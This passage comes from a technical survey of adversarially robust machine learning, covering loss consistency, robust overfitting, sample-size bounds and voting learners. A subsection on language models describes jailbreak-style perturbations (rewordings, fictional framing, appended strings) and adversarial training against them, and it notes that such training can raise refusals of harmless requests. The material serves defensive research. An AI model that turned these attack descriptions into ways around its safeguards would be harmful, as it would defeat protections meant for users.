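be the lowest expected loss at an input whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. For continuous, decreasing losses that tend to zero, ordinary consistency requires $C(\eta)<\phi(0)$ at every $\eta$ except 1/2, according to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025). Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is consistent against an adversary who can move inputs within a ball exactly when

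$$C(1/2)<\phi(0).$$

To be consistent under worst-case perturbations, a loss $\phi$ must penalize a score of zero more, on average, than some nonzero score $\alpha$ when both labels are equally likely. No convex loss does this, because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. This rules out the logistic loss and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-\alpha)$, both of which are consistent in ordinary learning.

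This took a few years to settle, partly because researchers disagreed about how to count a score of exactly zero. In 2021, Pranjal Awasthi and co-authors studied calibration, a related property defined one input at a time, and counted a zero score as an error for either label. Meunier and colleagues objected that under this rule no convex loss is consistent, even without an adversary. If a single input has both labels equally often, a score of zero minimises the convex loss but always counts as wrong. They showed that convex losses still fail against an adversary when zero is assigned to one of the labels. The plain sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ isn't convex, but it fails too, because its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ always add up to 1. They suspected that shifting the sigmoid sideways would fix this, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed it.

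Another safe choice is the $\rho$-margin loss,

$$\phi_\rho(\alpha)=\min\left\{1,\max\left(0,\,1-\alpha/\rho\right)\right\},$$

which is 1 for any wrong answer and falls to 0 once the score is right by at least $\rho$. For the network that is always wrong about the bonuses, its worst-case value is 1, while a confident constant classifier has 1/2. Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that the excess worst-case risk is never larger than the excess $\rho$-margin risk. The proof is short: the loss is never below the count of errors, and the lowest achievable values of the two are the same. They left bounds for other losses open, the subject of *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*.

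The $\rho$-margin loss is flat wherever the answer is wrong, so a misclassified image contributes nothing to the gradient descent update. This helps explain why people still use cross-entropy.

The counterexample needs a region where the best robust classifier could use either label equally well. Meunier and colleagues proved that if some classifier has zero worst-case risk, every margin loss that is consistent in ordinary learning is also consistent against the adversary. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) studies the cases in between and links consistency to whether the best robust classifier is essentially unique. In the bonus example it isn't, since "always yes" and "always no" do equally well. If photographs of different things are as well separated as Yang and colleagues' distance measurements suggest, inconsistency is probably not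 what limits robust networks.

The counterexample applies to only one of these two forms of TRADES. It fails for the two-label objective with a logistic loss scaled so that $\phi(0)=1$, and with $1/\lambda=6$, because the objective is about 2 for the network that is always wrong and about 1.18 for a constant score of 1. It still holds for the form with the KL divergence, because the network's probabilities hardly change when its answer flips from 50.25 per cent one way to 50.25 per cent the other, so the stability term is close to zero.

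With three or more labels, maximising cross-entropy can also miss errors. Suppose one version of an image gets probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two others. A second version gets 0.45 for the correct label, 0.50 for a wrong one and 0.05 for the last. Cross-entropy is higher on the first version (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) propose different objectives for the adversary and the network, so that the adversary looks for misclassified versions while the network minimises a smooth loss on whatever the adversary finds.

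### Robust overfitting

A network can also fit its perturbed training images well but do badly on new ones. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at radius 8/255, and reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The network's error on attacked test images rose from 43.2 per cent shortly after the first reduction to 51.4 per cent at the end of training, while its error on attacked training images kept falling.

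Long training usually doesn't harm ordinary image networks, even after they fit every training image, so people were surprised that the last half of adversarial training made the network worse.

The simplest remedy is to set some images aside, measure the error on attacked versions of them during training, and keep the version of the network with the lowest error. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images. None of these alone beat stopping early, though adding unlabelled images helped further. They found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the algorithmic improvements of the preceding years, including TRADES. So some of TRADES's nine-point lead over the 2017 network came from when training stopped rather than from its objective.

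Early stopping limits the gap between training and test performance but doesn't explain it. Montasser connects this gap to the failure of robust ERM in theory. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting among networks trained on different parts of the data might inspire better forms of adversarial training.

### More images and larger networks

More training images should help a network that overfits, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Researchers first added real photographs from other sources, then found that they could train a generative model on the same 50,000 images, produce as many new ones as they wanted, and label them with a separate classifier. In 2021 Sven Gowal and colleagues used generated images to reach 66.10 per cent accuracy under attack at radius 8/255, almost nine points above the previous best result without outside data. Zekai Wang and colleagues raised this to 70.69 per cent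 in 2023 with a better generator.

It's a little odd that generated images help, since the generator was trained only on data that was also available to the classifier. One plausible reason is that they fill in the space between the originals, so the network can't lower its loss by memorising the surroundings of each training image. The gains from a better generator fit that explanation but don't establish it.

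In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far the approach could go. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs with different networks, amounts of data and generators, then used the curves to plan a run that reached about 74 per cent, still the record in 2026. The curves level off near 90 per cent, and reaching that level would take an impractical amount of computation.

They also showed attacked images to people, whose accuracy also levelled off near 90 per cent, because some of the images no longer matched their labels. This problem can't be detected from the distances between training images. If a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels, then some of the remaining 26 per cent error comes from the perturbation set, but most of it is still due to the networks.

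For ImageNet, the usual maximum-norm radius is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. In 2023, Chang Liu and colleagues reported that a large transformer reached about 60 per cent accuracy under attack and about 79 per cent on unperturbed images. The accuracy under attack is hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 figure because ImageNet has a smaller radius and a thousand classes. On both collections, though, large networks trained on many images now withstand attacks that left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 45.8 per cent accuracy.

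### Language models

For a chatbot, the input is a request, and the label might be whether the model should help or refuse. The perturbation set contains other versions of the same request, which may be reworded, framed as fiction, or followed by a string of odd characters. An error occurs when the model refuses the original request but gives a harmful answer to one of these versions.

Searching the perturbed versions of a text input is slow because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. An attack has to swap words or symbols and run the model again after each swap, often thousands of times for one request. Repeating this search during training takes a great deal of computation.

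A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. A method that needs less computation adds a small shift to these numbers, or to the model's internal signals in a later layer, and limits the shift to a ball. Projected gradient ascent then works much as it does for images. But most points in the ball correspond to no text, and a rewording that changes every word may lie far outside it, so robustness to shifts is not guaranteed to carry over to rewordings. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues tested this in 2024 on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the robustness largely carried over for several kinds of text attack.

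The training data must also include harmless requests that the model should answer. Without them, a model could avoid all errors by refusing everything. Even with them, this training usually makes the model refuse more harmless requests, so attack success rates mean little unless the model is also tested for ordinary helpfulness.

In *MixAT* (2025), Csaba Dékány and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation by rewording a harmful request and then searching for a damaging shift around the rewording. They counted a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeded. This is another form of accuracy on a union of perturbation sets. The attacks broke fewer than 20 per cent of requests, compared with more than 50 per cent for earlier defences, and training took about as long as with shifts alone.

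In 2025, Shaopeng Fu and colleagues analysed attacks that add a string to the end of a request. In a simplified model of a transformer, they proved that training on strings of length about $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to withstand strings of length about $M$. Defending against strings a hundred times as long would therefore require training on strings only ten times as long. This saves computation because long strings are the hardest to search for.

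Text models, like image networks, can look robust when they aren't. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces some apparent gains to models whose confidence is far out of line with their accuracy. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged but makes its highest probability round to exactly 1. An attack that tries one word after another and checks for a drop in that probability then detects no change and fails. Rescaling the scores before the attack makes the drops detectable again, and the attack finds altered inputs that fool the model.

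## Working out how many examples make the sample trustworthy

Robust overfitting can leave a very large gap between training and test performance. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had an accuracy under attack of about 96 per cent on training images and about 47 per cent on test images. Later methods narrowed the gap to about 80 per cent in training and 60 per cent in testing, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

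We can detect such a gap after training by testing on fresh data. To bound it in advance, we need to know how many examples make the training sample reliable. We can't find this number by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the learned classifier, because the learner used the same examples to choose it.

### A guarantee for all classifiers at once

The usual solution is to require the sample to be accurate about every member of $H$ simultaneously. This property is uniform convergence. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

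$$\left|\hat R_U(h)-R_U(h)\right|\leq\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }h\in H.$$

Robust ERM then works, whichever classifier it picks. Let $\hat h$ be its choice and $h^*$ the best member of $H$. Then

$$R_U(\hat h)\leq\hat R_U(\hat h)+\varepsilon\leq\hat R_U(h^*)+\varepsilon\leq R_U(h^*)+2\varepsilon,$$

where the middle step holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest empirical worst-case risk.

If $H$ is finite, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each member and add up the failure probabilities. This gives uniform convergence once

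$$n\geq\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 classifiers, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives about 2,440 examples. The perturbation sets don't appear in it and may be infinite, because each classifier's worst-case loss on an example is still 0 or 1.

The perturbation sets do matter when $H$ is infinite. We then have to count the patterns of losses that $H$ can produce on a sample. In ordinary learning, this is the same as counting labellings, because once the true labels are fixed, each labelling gives a different pattern of errors. With an adversary, the worst-case losses can be more complex than $H$.

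Suppose each filter in $H$ blocks exactly one text. No filter blocks two texts, so $d=1$. Take two legitimate messages, one with versions $a$ and $c$, the other with versions $b$ and $c$. A filter that blocks $a$ fails on the first message only, one that blocks $b$ fails on the second only, one that blocks $c$ fails on both, and one that blocks any other text fails on neither. All four patterns of loss occur, so the VC dimension of the losses is at least 2.

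The same trick works for $m$ messages if there is one text for every non-empty group of them, and each message can become the text of any group it belongs to. Each message then has $k=2^{m-1}$ versions, and the losses have dimension at least $1+\log_2k$, which is 8 when each message has 128 versions. If the number of versions is unlimited, the dimension can be infinite even though $d=1$, and fitting the sample can then fail however large the sample is.

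For many natural classes, the adversary doesn't increase the dimension. A threshold on hours is wrong about a deserving employee exactly when it is above the lowest version of the record, and wrong about an undeserving one exactly when it is at or below the highest version. For any two employees, some pattern of losses is therefore impossible, so the dimension stays at 1. Daniel Cullina and colleagues showed in 2018 that the dimension also doesn't increase for linear classifiers when the perturbation sets are balls.

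### Counting patterns on short lists

With at most $k$ versions per input, $m$ examples have at most $mk$ versions between them. By the bound on labellings, $H$ can label these in at most $(emk/d)^d$ ways. A labelling of all the versions determines which examples contain an error, so there are no more loss patterns than that. If the losses can form all $2^m$ patterns, then

$$2^m\leq\left(\frac{emk}{d}\right)^d,$$

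which limits $m$ to the order of $d\log k$. For $d=10$ and $k=100$, the inequality fails once $m$ exceeds 116. The filters that block one text show that the factor of $\log k$ is sometimes necessary.

Attias derives the resulting sample sizes for robust ERM, in a chapter based on the 2022 journal paper. In the realizable case it needs at most the order of

$$\frac{d\log k}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

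examples, and in the agnostic case the order of $(d\log k+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. This settled a question from 2019, when Montasser and colleagues had obtained a similar dependence on $k$ with an improper learner and didn't know whether robust ERM could match it.

### What mixtures cost

The reweighting algorithm outputs a mixture of hypotheses, and uniform convergence over $H$ doesn't cover mixtures. Feige and colleagues' original guarantee covers them for finite $H$, with a sample of order $\log(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$. The fourth power arises because the algorithm mixes about $T=\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ hypotheses, which can be chosen in at most $|H|^T$ ways. Replacing $|H|$ with $|H|^T$ in the formula for finite classes multiplies the sample size by $T$, which gives $1/\varepsilon^4$ and an extra $\ln k$.

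To handle infinite classes, Attias and colleagues used a finer measure of complexity. Toss a fair coin for each training example, recording $\sigma_i=1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails, and see how well some member of a class $\mathcal F$ of loss functions can match the tosses. The Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ on the sample is the average of the best match,

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i,y_i)\right].$$

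A single function scores 0, because the tosses average out. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample scores 1/2, by choosing 1 wherever the coin shows heads. If $\mathcal F$ contains the worst-case losses of all the classifiers in question, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ each of them satisfies

$$R_U(h)\leq\hat R_U(h)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

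A score of 1/2 makes the right-hand side at least 1, so the bound is then useless.

Averaging functions never raises this score, because an average matches the tosses exactly as well as its members do on average and so can't beat the best of them. This doesn't show that allowing mixtures of hypotheses leaves the score unchanged, because a mixture's worst-case loss can differ from the average of its members' worst-case losses. In the earlier example with three versions and three hypotheses, every hypothesis had a worst-case loss of 1, while the even mixture had a worst-case loss of 1/3.

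We can avoid this problem by numbering the versions in each list and considering one position at a time. The errors that members of $H$ make on the $j$th version form a class of VC dimension at most $d$, with Rademacher complexity of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. At a fixed position, mixing members of $H$ does not increase this complexity. We still have to account for the maximum over the $k$ positions.

We can also count patterns here. On $m$ examples, each position allows at most $(em/d)^d$ patterns, so all $k$ positions allow at most $(em/d)^{dk}$, which limits the dimension of the maximum to order $dk\log k$. For $d=10$ and $k=100$, the limit is about 11,600, which is $k$ times the 116 for single classifiers. The count is larger because each position can use a different hypothesis.

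A dimension of $dk\log k$ corresponds to the sample size in the 2019 version of the work, $(dk\log k+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. But the count takes the maximum before any mixing, and a maximum of averages is not in general an average of maxima. The 2022 version mixes first and then applies a general theorem about maxima, which multiplies the Rademacher complexity by about $\sqrt k$ and some logarithms. For any $\alpha>0$, the sample size becomes of order

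$$\frac{kd\,\log^{3/2+\alpha}(kd)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table compares the formulas for $d=10$, $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, with natural logarithms and without constants or the $\delta$ term.

| What the guarantee covers | Sample size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures, 2019 version | $dk\log k/\varepsilon^2$ | 460,000 |
| Mixtures, 2022 version, $\alpha$ near 0 | $kd\log^{3/2}(kd)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,800,000 |
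| Robust ERM, agnostic | $d\log k/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,600 |
| Robust ERM, realizable | $d\log k/\varepsilon$ | 460 |

The figures of 460,000 and 460 apply to different problems. The first is for a learner that competes with the best mixture, is judged by how often the mixture errs on the worst version, and has no guarantee that any classifier is perfect. The second is for a learner that outputs one member of $H$ when some member is perfect. Including the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which the table omits, would raise 460 to about 1,060. The sample sizes for the two agnostic problems differ by a factor of $k$.

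It isn't clear that mixtures need so much more data. Attias describes another method that needs about $d\log k/\varepsilon^4$ examples, which improves on the 2019 formula when $k$ is larger than $1/\varepsilon^2$. In 2024 he listed as an open question whether $d\log k/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

### Where dimension enters for norm balls

A ball contains infinitely many versions, so none of the formulas with $k$ applies to it. Yin and colleagues calculated the Rademacher complexity directly for linear classifiers under maximum-norm changes of up to $r$. The adversary lowers the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ by $r\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The match between these lowered margins and the coin tosses is

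$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i y_i\,w\cdot x_i\;-\;r\|w\|_1\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

The first term is the ordinary one. In the second, the average of $n$ tosses is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ away from zero. It helps the match only when its sign is negative, which happens about half the time, so it adds at most

$$\frac{r\,\max_w\|w\|_1}{2\sqrt n}$$

to the Rademacher complexity. The number of features, $p$, enters through the maximum. If the learner limits the Euclidean length of $w$ to $W$, it can still spread the weight evenly over all the features, and $\|w\|_1$ reaches $W\sqrt p$. If it limits $\|w\|_1$ itself to $W$, there is no dependence on $p$. Yin and colleagues proved matching lower bounds, so some power of $p$ is unavoidable under a limit on the Euclidean length. They also showed that the adversary never lowers the complexity.

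For CIFAR-10 photographs, with $r=8/255$ and weights of Euclidean length at most 1, the extra term is about $0.87/\sqrt n$, which is small beside the ordinary term of about $28/\sqrt n$ for images of medium brightness. The loss of margin probably matters more. With evenly spread weights, the adversary reduces the margin by 1.74, and a bound on the number of errors divides the complexity by the remaining margin. In the experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew with the number of features and shrank with a penalty on $\|w\|_1$, both in the direction the theory predicts.

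*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020), by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, gives bounds for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. Its bounds for linear classifiers improve on earlier ones even without an adversary.

Networks are harder to analyze because no formula gives the worst perturbed version of an input. Yin and colleagues proved that the dependence on dimension persists for networks. For those with one hidden layer of ReLUs, they also replaced the true worst-case loss with a computable upper bound and found no explicit dependence on dimension if the first layer's weights have a bounded sum of absolute values. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that such results measure the complexity of the substitute loss, so they can't bound the gap between training and test performance under the real attack.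 They still bound the test risk, but only in terms of the substitute loss on the training sample, which may be far above the true loss.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, derived bounds that depend on the complexity of both the network class and the set of perturbations. For smooth losses, they also obtained the first fast rates for adversarial deep learning, meaning that the bound on the gap can shrink like $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$ when the training loss is close to zero.

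### Two Gaussian clouds

A large upper bound doesn't prove that a learner needs many examples. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave an example where the need is real. Each label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=y\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown centre with $p$ coordinates of typical size 1, and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ grows like $p^{1/4}$. The adversary can change every feature by up to $r$, which we take to be 1/2.

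The natural learner averages $y_ix_i$ over its $n$ examples and uses the result as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. Each weight is then the true coordinate plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $p=10{,}000$ features and $\sigma=5$, the noise in each weight after one example is five times the signal. This hardly matters on unperturbed inputs, because the signals add up across features while the noise largely cancels.

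The adversary lowers the margin by $r\|w\|_1$. Because this norm sums the absolute values of the weights, even weights that are pure noise add to the reduction instead of cancelling out.

| Examples | Ordinary risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | almost 100% |
| 4 | practically 0 | about 71% |
| 10 | practically 0 | about 0.4% |

If $p$ rises 16-fold and $\sigma$ doubles, one example still gives an ordinary risk below 0.01 per cent. But the number of examples needed to bring the worst-case risk down to a half rises from about 5 to about 19, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt p$.

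No other learner can do much better. Suppose the coordinates of $\theta$ are themselves standard Gaussian draws. After $n$ examples, the best estimate $m_j$ of a coordinate has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}},$$

and the largest of all $p$ estimates is about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ times that. As long as even the largest is below $r$, the adversary can subtract $ym_j$ from every feature of a new input. Given everything in the sample, positive and negative inputs then look exactly alike, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt p$, the learner can't escape this until $n$ reaches the order of $\sqrt p/\log p$.

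This lower bound is informative only in very high dimensions. For $p=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=5$, it doesn't rule out success with one example, although the averaging learner needs several.

The result is consistent with the 2026 guarantees, under which an adversary doesn't raise the order of the sample size. Those guarantees cover the hardest distribution for each class, and for linear classifiers on $p$ features, the hardest distribution requires on the order of $p$ examples with or without an adversary. The Gaussian clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning, and the adversary removes much of that advantage. Montasser and colleagues point out that sample sizes for particular distributions are hard to characterise even in ordinary learning.

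Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The networks needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on unperturbed images. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off while accuracy under attack was still rising. On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white, adding thresholds that push pixels towards black or white reduced the number of images needed. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the type of classifier as well as on the distribution.

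### Replacing labels with unlabelled examples

In the Gaussian example, the learner needs more inputs but hardly any more labels. With 10,000 features, the classifier trained on one labelled example correctly labels more than 99.99 per cent of unperturbed inputs. It can therefore label ten more inputs, almost certainly without a mistake. Averaging those ten gives a worst-case risk of about 0.4 per cent, the same as with ten true labels. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues proved that this method, called self-training, closes the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' model. They then added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy under attack by more than five percentage points over the best earlier results.

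*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) bases a similar proposal on the division that TRADES makes between ordinary risk and instability. If $U(x)$ contains $x$, then

$$R_U(h)\leq R(h)+\Pr\left[\exists z\in U(x):h(z)\neq h(x)\right].$$

A learner can estimate and reduce the second term with unlabelled inputs.

For general classes, Attias reports how many labels a learner still needs if it has as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised learner would need labelled ones. In the realizable case the number is about

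$$\frac{d_U+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d_U$ is the largest number of inputs whose whole perturbation sets $H$ can label in every combination. It never exceeds $d$ and can be far smaller. An extreme case comes from Montasser and colleagues, in which $H$ contains every possible classifier and the adversary can turn any input into any other. Then $d$ is infinite, but $d_U=1$, because only "always yes" and "always no" can withstand the adversary. If one of them is perfect, a single labelled example reveals which.

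## Why fitting the sample can fail and voting succeeds

Uniform convergence is enough for robust ERM to work, but some classes of finite VC dimension lack it. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues built a class with $d=1$ that neither robust ERM nor any other method that outputs a member of $H$ can learn robustly, however large the sample.

### Filters with hidden errors

In the earlier example of losses more complex than $H$, the messages shared versions. Now suppose two legitimate messages, $x_1$ and $x_2$, share none. An adversary can leave each message $x_i$ unchanged or turn it into $a_i$ or $b_i$. The class $H$ contains four filters, each of which blocks only the texts listed for it in the second column.

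| Filter | Blocks | Fails on $x_1$ | Fails on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_{00}$ | nothing | no | no |
| $h_{10}$ | $a_1$ | yes | no |
| $h_{01}$ | $a_2$ | no | yes |
| $h_{11}$ | $b_1$ and $b_2$ | yes | yes |

To label two texts in every possible way, $H$ would need a filter that blocks both and another that blocks only the first. $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the only two texts that any filter blocks together, and no filter blocks just one of them, so $d=1$. But the last two columns contain all four combinations, so the worst-case losses have VC dimension at least 2.

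The same construction works for any number $m$ of messages. It uses one filter for each of the $2^m$ sets of messages, and each filter fails on the messages in its set by blocking a hidden version of each one that no other filter blocks. So $d$ stays at 1 while the losses form all $2^m$ patterns. The class of filters is strange, but the perturbation sets can be ordinary balls that don't overlap.

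### Why no member of the class is a safe choice

So far $H$ contains a filter that blocks nothing, which is perfect for legitimate messages. The next example has three messages and only three filters, each of which fails on exactly one message. The company receives two of the messages equally often and never receives the third. The filter that fails on the third message is therefore perfect.

Suppose the learner has one training example, $x_1$. It can rule out the filter that fails on $x_1$, but it can't tell whether $x_2$ or $x_3$ is the missing message. If both are equally likely, either remaining filter has a worst-case risk of 1/2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/4.

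More examples don't help if the number of messages grows with them. For a sample of size $n$, suppose there are $3n$ messages and, for each group of $n$ messages, one filter that fails on exactly that group. The mail contains only $2n$ of the messages. The learner has seen at most $n$ different messages, and each message it hasn't seen still has at least a 1/2 chance of being in the mail. Whichever filter it chooses fails on $n$ messages. On average, at least $n/2$ of these are among the $2n$ in the mail, so the average risk is again at least 1/4.

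An average risk of 1/4 means that the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because if that probability is $p$, the average is at most $p+(1-p)/8$. The average also covers the possible choices of mail, so for any given learner, at least one choice gives a risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

With far more than $n$ examples, the learner would see every message in this mail and find the perfect filter. To make proper learners fail at every sample size with a single class, Montasser and colleagues joined the classes for $n=1,2,3,\dots$, giving each its own group of messages. A filter built for one group blocks every original message in the other groups, so using it there doesn't help the learner. The joined class still has $d=1$. For every $n$ and every proper learner, some distribution gives a worst-case risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though $H$ contains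 a perfect filter for that distribution. A different loss function or a penalty on complicated filters doesn't help, because the learner still has to output a member of $H$.

An improper learner can avoid this failure by voting. At most one filter built for a group blocks any given hidden text, so at least two of any three different filters for that group let it through. The majority vote of the three is therefore right about every version of every message in the group. Voting worked the same way for the three hypotheses that each failed on a different version of one input.

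Nobody has shown such a gap between proper and improper learning for a class people use. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks has one.

### The learners of 2019 and 2022

Montasser and colleagues also found the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. It runs robust ERM on every group of about $d$ training examples and collects the resulting classifiers. The training inputs may have infinitely many versions, but the collected classifiers can give them only finitely many patterns of labels, so the learner keeps one version for each pattern. It then uses boosting to find a majority vote that labels every kept version correctly.

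Finally, it reduces this vote to about $d^*$ classifiers. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of hypotheses and points. It is the largest number of hypotheses in $H$ that together give every possible combination of answers as the point varies. For thresholds $d^*=1$, because no record can earn a bonus under a cutoff of 40 hours but not under one of 30. In general $d^*$ is at most $2^{d+1}-1$, and some classes reach this limit.

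About $d$ examples determine each classifier in the vote, so about $k=d\,d^*$ examples determine the whole vote. This limits how badly it can overfit. There are at most $n^k$ ways to pick $k$ examples in order, and a vote with risk above $\varepsilon$ gets the other $n-k$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$. By the same argument as for a finite class, a vote that is right on the whole sample has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a worst-case risk of at most

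$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

The sample size is therefore of order $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithms and the $\delta$ term. For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is of order $d$, so the sample size is roughly $d^2/\varepsilon$, but in the worst case it is exponential in $d$. The learner also calls robust ERM about $n^d$ times, which is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 examples and $d=10$. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a better learner could make the dependence on $d$ linear, and named bagging as one method to consider.

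*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) constructs a learner that is nearly the best possible for each class and perturbation map. It uses a graph in which each vertex is a dataset of $n$ labelled examples that some member of $H$ gets right in every version. An edge joins two datasets that differ in one example if the two differing examples have opposite labels and share a version $z$. The learner can't determine which of the two datasets is the real one from $z$ and the other $n-1$ examples, so it needs a rule that picks one end of every edge.

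If every dataset has at most $D$ examples for which the rule ever picks the wrong end, the learner's average worst-case risk is at most $D/n$. The best rule is therefore the one that makes $D$ smallest. With $2n-1$ examples, the resulting learner's average risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with $n$.

The graph also gives a dimension, $D_U(H)$, that is finite exactly when $H$ is learnable under $U$. In the realizable case, the necessary sample size is of order $D_U(H)/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. But the best general bound on this dimension in terms of $d$ still came from the 2019 learner, so it too could be exponential in $d$. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that $D_U(H)$ is at most a constant times $d$, and Montasser's paper of August 2026 proved it.

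### Bagging robust classifiers

Voting helps slightly even without an adversary. For some classes, every proper learner needs on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable case, while the best improper learners need only $d/\varepsilon$. Larsen, in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved in 2023 that bagging is one of these. Bagging dates from 1996 and trains a classifier on each of many random resamples of the data, then takes a majority vote. Montasser replaced ERM with robust ERM:

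1. Pick a whole number $t$ at random from $n/4$ to $n-1$.
2. Draw $t$ examples at random, with replacement, from the first $t$ examples of the sample.
3. Run robust ERM on them.
4. Repeat these steps $N$ times, where $N$ is of order $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$, and output the majority vote.

In the realizable case, this reaches worst-case risk $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ from a sample of order

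$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The argument for voting starts with an adversary who must choose one version $\phi(x)$ of every input before the learner draws its sample. Against this adversary, the problem is ordinary learning with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. The replacement doesn't raise the VC dimension, and robust ERM classifies $\phi(x)$ correctly for every input in the sample, so its average error is of order $d/n$ up to a logarithm.

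Now let $\phi(x)$ be the version of $x$ on which robust ERM fails most often, across all the samples it might receive. This choice depends on the distribution but not on the particular sample, so the guarantee for ordinary learning still applies. If $\hat h_S$ is the classifier that robust ERM returns on sample $S$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_S\left[\hat h_S(z)\neq y\right]\right]$$

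is small. For a single robust ERM, the adversary sees the classifier first, and the quantity that matters is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat h_S(z)\neq y\right]\right],$$

which can be 1/4 or more at every sample size, as the filters with hidden errors show. The two quantities differ in the same way as the risks of a random classifier when the adversary moves before and after the draw. A majority vote over many samples is close to the first case, because the adversary needs a single version that fools at least half of the classifiers.

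The learner has only one sample, so it uses resamples instead of fresh samples. Each resample has about a 37 per cent chance of leaving out any given example. The classifiers trained without an example show how the vote would treat a new example, and Montasser's proof uses them to bound the risk.

### A proof by counting subsets

In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same realizable rate with a different way of resampling. Their learner tosses a fair coin for each training example to decide whether to keep it, and runs robust ERM on the examples it keeps. The exact version of this method, binomial bagging, takes a vote over all $2^n$ subsets of the sample. This is hopeless to compute but easy to analyse. (Both 2026 papers disclose help from AI models. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from a long exchange between themselves, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and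 Fable 5.)

Suppose some member of $H$ makes no worst-case errors on a given sample. We leave out each example $i$ in turn and classify it by the vote over all subsets of the remaining examples. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which the vote is wrong on some version of $x_i$. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that $q\leq60d$, however large the sample is. A single robust ERM has no such limit, since with the filters above it may fail on every example we leave out.

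Each bad example $i$ has some version $z_i$ on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the subsets that omit example $i$ produce a classifier that is wrong on $z_i$. These subsets make up at least a quarter of all subsets, so on average a random subset's classifier is wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ versions $z_i$.

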